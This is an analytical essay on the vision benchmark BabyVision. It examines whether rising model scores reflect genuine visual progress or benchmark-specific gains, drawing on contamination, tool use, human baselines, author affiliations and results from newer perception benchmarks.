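Models can also score points without using the picture or having memorized it. When researchers removed the images in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, three models answered 0 to every question in one task and 3 to every question in another, and scored 51% and 43%. BabyVision has 75 questions whose answer is a count, and a model could learn which numbers are common. But even if the same number were right for half of them, giving it every time would add less than ten points to the total.

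### Training on similar puzzles

Training on similar puzzles is easy to arrange and harder to detect than leaked answers. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training puzzles by the same method used for the test, and training a small model on them raised its score by 4.8 points. A large developer could collect far more puzzles or generate them with software.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*, show how much practice can help when the training and test puzzles are very similar. Their benchmark, ChildBench, has 5,346 questions like those in early-learning workbooks, including odd-one-out puzzles, paper folding, counting and following lines. They made most of the pictures by filling 86 templates with different drawings, for example replacing animals with fruit. Each template produced about 54 pictures on average.

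They then trained eight open models on 70% of the questions and tested them on another 20%. The training used LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting only a small number of added parameters. All eight models improved on the test set, by between 1.4 and 19.2 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the best result, rising from 32.9% to 52.0%. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the layouts, since training and test pictures can share a template.

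Apart from the experiment in the original paper, no developer is known to have trained a model on BabyVision-style puzzles to raise its score. Developers publish little about their training data, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Practice on one visual task can improve performance on others. In the squiggle experiments by Shahgir and colleagues, a model trained to match nameless shapes also became better at matching mazes and faces, which were not in its training data. A higher score from training on puzzles would be misleading mainly if the model didn't improve on visual tasks outside the benchmark.

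ChildBench can't yet show whether the 2026 gains on BabyVision carry over to other tests, because its published results cover only older models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.6% on a sample of 500 questions, and GPT-4o scored 37.4%.

The human score of 96% on ChildBench comes from two five-year-olds who answered 100 questions with their parents present. Liu and colleagues used a strict rule, counting a question as correct only if both children got it right, but two children are far too few to represent their age group. The parents may have helped, at least by explaining the questions. On BabyVision-Mini the average six-year-old scored about 65%, so ChildBench is probably much easier for children, or the two children were unusually able or well supported.

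### The authors' employers

Five of BabyVision's authors list Moonshot AI as an affiliation, two list StepFun and one lists Alibaba. *BabyVision* also thanks people at Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Xiaomi for discussions and feedback. All five companies had models in the January results. Their staff could have known early what kinds of puzzle the test contained. Companies also have an interest in benchmarks on which their next models will show progress.

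Nothing in the January results suggests that the test favoured these companies, since Moonshot's model came last and StepFun's came third from last. In July, when Moonshot tested five leading models with Python, the top two were from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not among the authors' affiliations. The rise in scores therefore extends beyond companies connected to the benchmark.

The connection matters more for the highest scores, which are the 95.4% reported for a Moonshot model with Python and the 82.0% reported for an Alibaba model without tools. Outside testers should repeat both tests before anyone relies on the scores.

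*ResVision* is the nearest thing so far to an outside check on Moonshot's results. Kimi K3 scored 80.8% there with enlarged images and a cropping tool. Moonshot reported 85.7% with Python, and the two scores are close enough that Moonshot is unlikely to have seriously exaggerated.

### Comparing 95% with Python to 94.1% for adults

Kimi K3.1 Pro's reported 95.4% exceeds the adult average of 94.1%, but the two figures do not measure the same thing. The model could run code on the pictures, while Chen and colleagues mention no such aid for the 16 adults. An adult with image-editing software and plenty of time might score higher, since many of the puzzles are tedious to do by eye.

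A model's score without tools is the fairer comparison with unaided adults. The best reported score is 82.0%, about 47 questions behind the adults. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a model doesn't get tired or bored over 388 puzzles.

The gap between 95.4% and 94.1% is also very small. One question is worth

100 / 388 = 0.26 points,

so the gap is five questions. The model missed about 18 and the average adult missed about 23. If the puzzles are a random sample of those the team might have used, and the two sets of errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. That is larger than the gap itself.

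Errors in the answer key matter more at this level than they did in January. If eight of its answers were wrong, a perfect solver would score 97.9%. A model that beats the average of the 16 adults does not necessarily beat a careful adult, since some of the 16 may have scored above 95.4%.

### Similar skills on new pictures

New questions avoid most of these problems, because a model can't have memorised answers that nobody had written when it was trained. The new test closest to BabyVision in subject is *HumanSightBench*, which a team at ByteDance Seed released in November 2026. It has 2,876 short-answer questions about pictures, and its categories include fine-grained discrimination and visual tracking.

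The ByteDance team accepted a question only if it was clear, had one answer and could not be answered without the picture. Three people working independently also had to answer it correctly. A model gets credit for a question if it is right at least once in three attempts. This measure, called pass@3, is more generous than BabyVision's average over attempts.

The team tested two Alibaba models that help to show how far the gains carry over. Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking was the best open model on BabyVision in January, with 22.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max is the model with the reported 82.0%. The last column shows the net share of the older model's errors that disappeared:

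| Questions | Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking | Qwen3.8-Max | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanSightBench, fine-grained discrimination | 19.3% | 61.9% | 53% |
| HumanSightBench, visual tracking | 21.2% | 57.6% | 46% |
| HumanSightBench, space understanding | 26.2% | 64.5% | 52% |
| HumanSightBench, counting | 8.4% | 22.9% | 16% |
| HumanSightBench, all questions | 32.4% | 63.9% | 47% |
| BabyVision, no tools | 22.2% | 82.0% (reported) | 77% |

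In the three categories most like BabyVision's, the newer model made about half as many errors as the older one. It can't have achieved this by memorising BabyVision. Its improvement on BabyVision itself was larger, as one would expect if part of that improvement were specific to the benchmark. But this difference depends on the unconfirmed 82.0%, and it could also come from the scoring rule or from the ByteDance team's removal of questions that models already answered reliably.

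That selection lowers every model's score, and probably lowers newer models' scores most. The best score on HumanSightBench, 65.6% for GPT-6 Astra, therefore does not measure how well the model sees in general. It does show that many questions that are easy for people are still hard for the model.

GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the grid questions and 84% of the line-tracing questions, though there appear to be only 25 line-tracing questions. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions, and no other model did better. In one counting example, there are 106 rings of a particular colour to count. Four leading models gave totals from 16 to 171, and three of them gave a different total on every attempt.

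Another example shows a speech bubble with the misspelt word "cirto". All four models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. They apparently reported a likely word instead of the letters on the page. Guessing what is likely helps a model with ordinary pictures but leads to errors on tests of exact sight.

A model can apparently score nearly 90% on BabyVision with Python and still be poor at tracing lines without it. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.9% on BabyVision when it could run code. On HumanSightBench, where the ByteDance team describes no tools, it scored 37.2%, only about five points above the older Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking. It solved 28% of the line-tracing questions, fewer than the Qwen model's 32%. The two models had different image settings, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have used less reasoning effort than in July.

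### Tests built around what models get wrong

PerceptionBench, from July 2026, is more diagnostic. According to the ByteDance team, its makers studied how models fail on existing multimodal tests and wrote simple questions that each target one perceptual skill. The best model reportedly scored about 60%, in the same month that five models using Python scored between 81% and 91% on BabyVision. PerceptionBench is not fully independent of BabyVision, since two names on its author list, Haoning Wu and Haoyu Lu, also appear among BabyVision's Moonshot authors.

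*ZeroBench* went further and included only questions that no leading model could answer, so every model scored 0% when the test was released. A year later, the best model answered 19% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts, but only 6% all five times. The gap suggests that models were often right by luck or by an unreliable method.

Scores on ZeroBench have risen since. In Moonshot's July tests, giving models Python alone raised the share of questions they answered correctly at least once by as much as 23 points, so at least one model must have passed the earlier 19%. The rise shows that code helps with more than children's puzzles. But ZeroBench is a poor guide to how far models are from human sight, because its makers chose questions that were hard for models, which guaranteed low scores at the start.

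### Inferring what a picture does not show

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, released in October 2026 by researchers at Scale AI and Elorian, tests the ability to infer answers that are never directly visible, which BabyVision leaves out. Its 522 tasks use 288 pictures and 234 video clips, and include judging whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars and explaining why a person stops running after a bus. The researchers rejected any task that could be solved by looking more closely at the picture.

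BabyVision started with 3,466 tasks and kept 522 after three rounds of review. The paper's description of the review does not mention removing tasks that models could solve, which makes the low model scores more informative than those on ZeroBench. Twenty people, answering in their own words as the models did, scored 93.1%, while the closest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The human score is partly a result of the selection, since reviewers had to agree unanimously on every answer.

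Four of the models that Moonshot tested on BabyVision in July also took this test, without tools:

| Model | BabyVision, with Python | Humanity's Sixth Sense, all tasks | Humanity's Sixth Sense, pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 34.5% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 30.0% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 23.5% | 27.2% |

The four models rank in the same order on both tests, which would happen by chance one time in 24. On pictures alone, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 swap places, though they are less than a point apart. Higher BabyVision scores seem to go with better results on quite different visual tasks, but four models is a small sample, and the stronger ones may simply be better at everything.

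Newer models have also improved on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. OpenAI's best score rose from 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 53.6% with GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna was no better than its predecessor. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so the questions are unlikely to have been in the models' training data, although some of the pictures and clips may have been.

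Models did better on some of the tasks when they could use Claude Code or Codex, programs that let a model work through many steps and run code. On a subset of 388 tasks, Claude Code raised Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3%. The best result was 59.3%, for GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

Across four such pairings of model and program, failures caused by missing an important detail fell from 154 to 110. Failures caused by misreading depth, such as assuming that two objects that overlap in the picture are lined up in space, fell only from 102 to 101. Code can enlarge a detail or measure a gap in a flat image, but it can't measure a distance that the picture doesn't record. BabyVision has relatively few puzzles that depend on depth, which is one reason its scores could rise so far with Python.

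### Real progress or progress on puzzles

The higher scores could mean that models' sight has greatly improved in the skills BabyVision tests but remains weak in others, or that the models have mostly become better at this kind of puzzle. Low scores on newer tests don't show which is true, because the makers of several of those tests looked for questions that models get wrong. A more useful check is whether models that improved on BabyVision also improved elsewhere.

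The models' sight did improve considerably. The Alibaba models made about half as many errors on new questions about tracking, space and small differences, and successive Claude models improved on tasks that have little in common with those in a children's workbook. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) were more positive still. For a Chinese-language annual report on image understanding, they tested 28 models on original questions designed to prevent cheating. They concluded that basic visual ability was mature overall and that the main weakness was now in judging whether an image is beautiful or well composed. Their test covers image understanding broadly, so their conclusion is compatible with models still failing at exact counting.

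There is also good evidence that BabyVision exaggerates the pace. *ResVision* reports results for 29 benchmarks, one of which is BabyVision. Enlarging the images raised Kimi K3's average over all 29 by 1.64 points. BabyVision alone rose by 19.0 points, so the average gain on the other 28 was

(29 × 1.64 − 19.0) / 28 = 1.0 point.

The same calculation gives 2.0 points for Qwen 3.8 and 1.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A change that greatly raises a BabyVision score can therefore make little difference to scores on most other visual tests. Many of those tests depend more on knowledge, or the models already scored high on them. Still, only the size of the picture had changed, and anyone who judged the models by BabyVision alone would have thought their sight had improved enormously.

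The first reading fits the evidence better, if it is limited to scores achieved without tools. Memorisation and favouritism can't explain gains that also appear on unseen questions from unconnected teams. It is uncertain how much of the remaining rise is specific to BabyVision, and the amount may differ between developers. Testing old and new models on altered BabyVision puzzles, with the same image size and no code, would do much to settle this.
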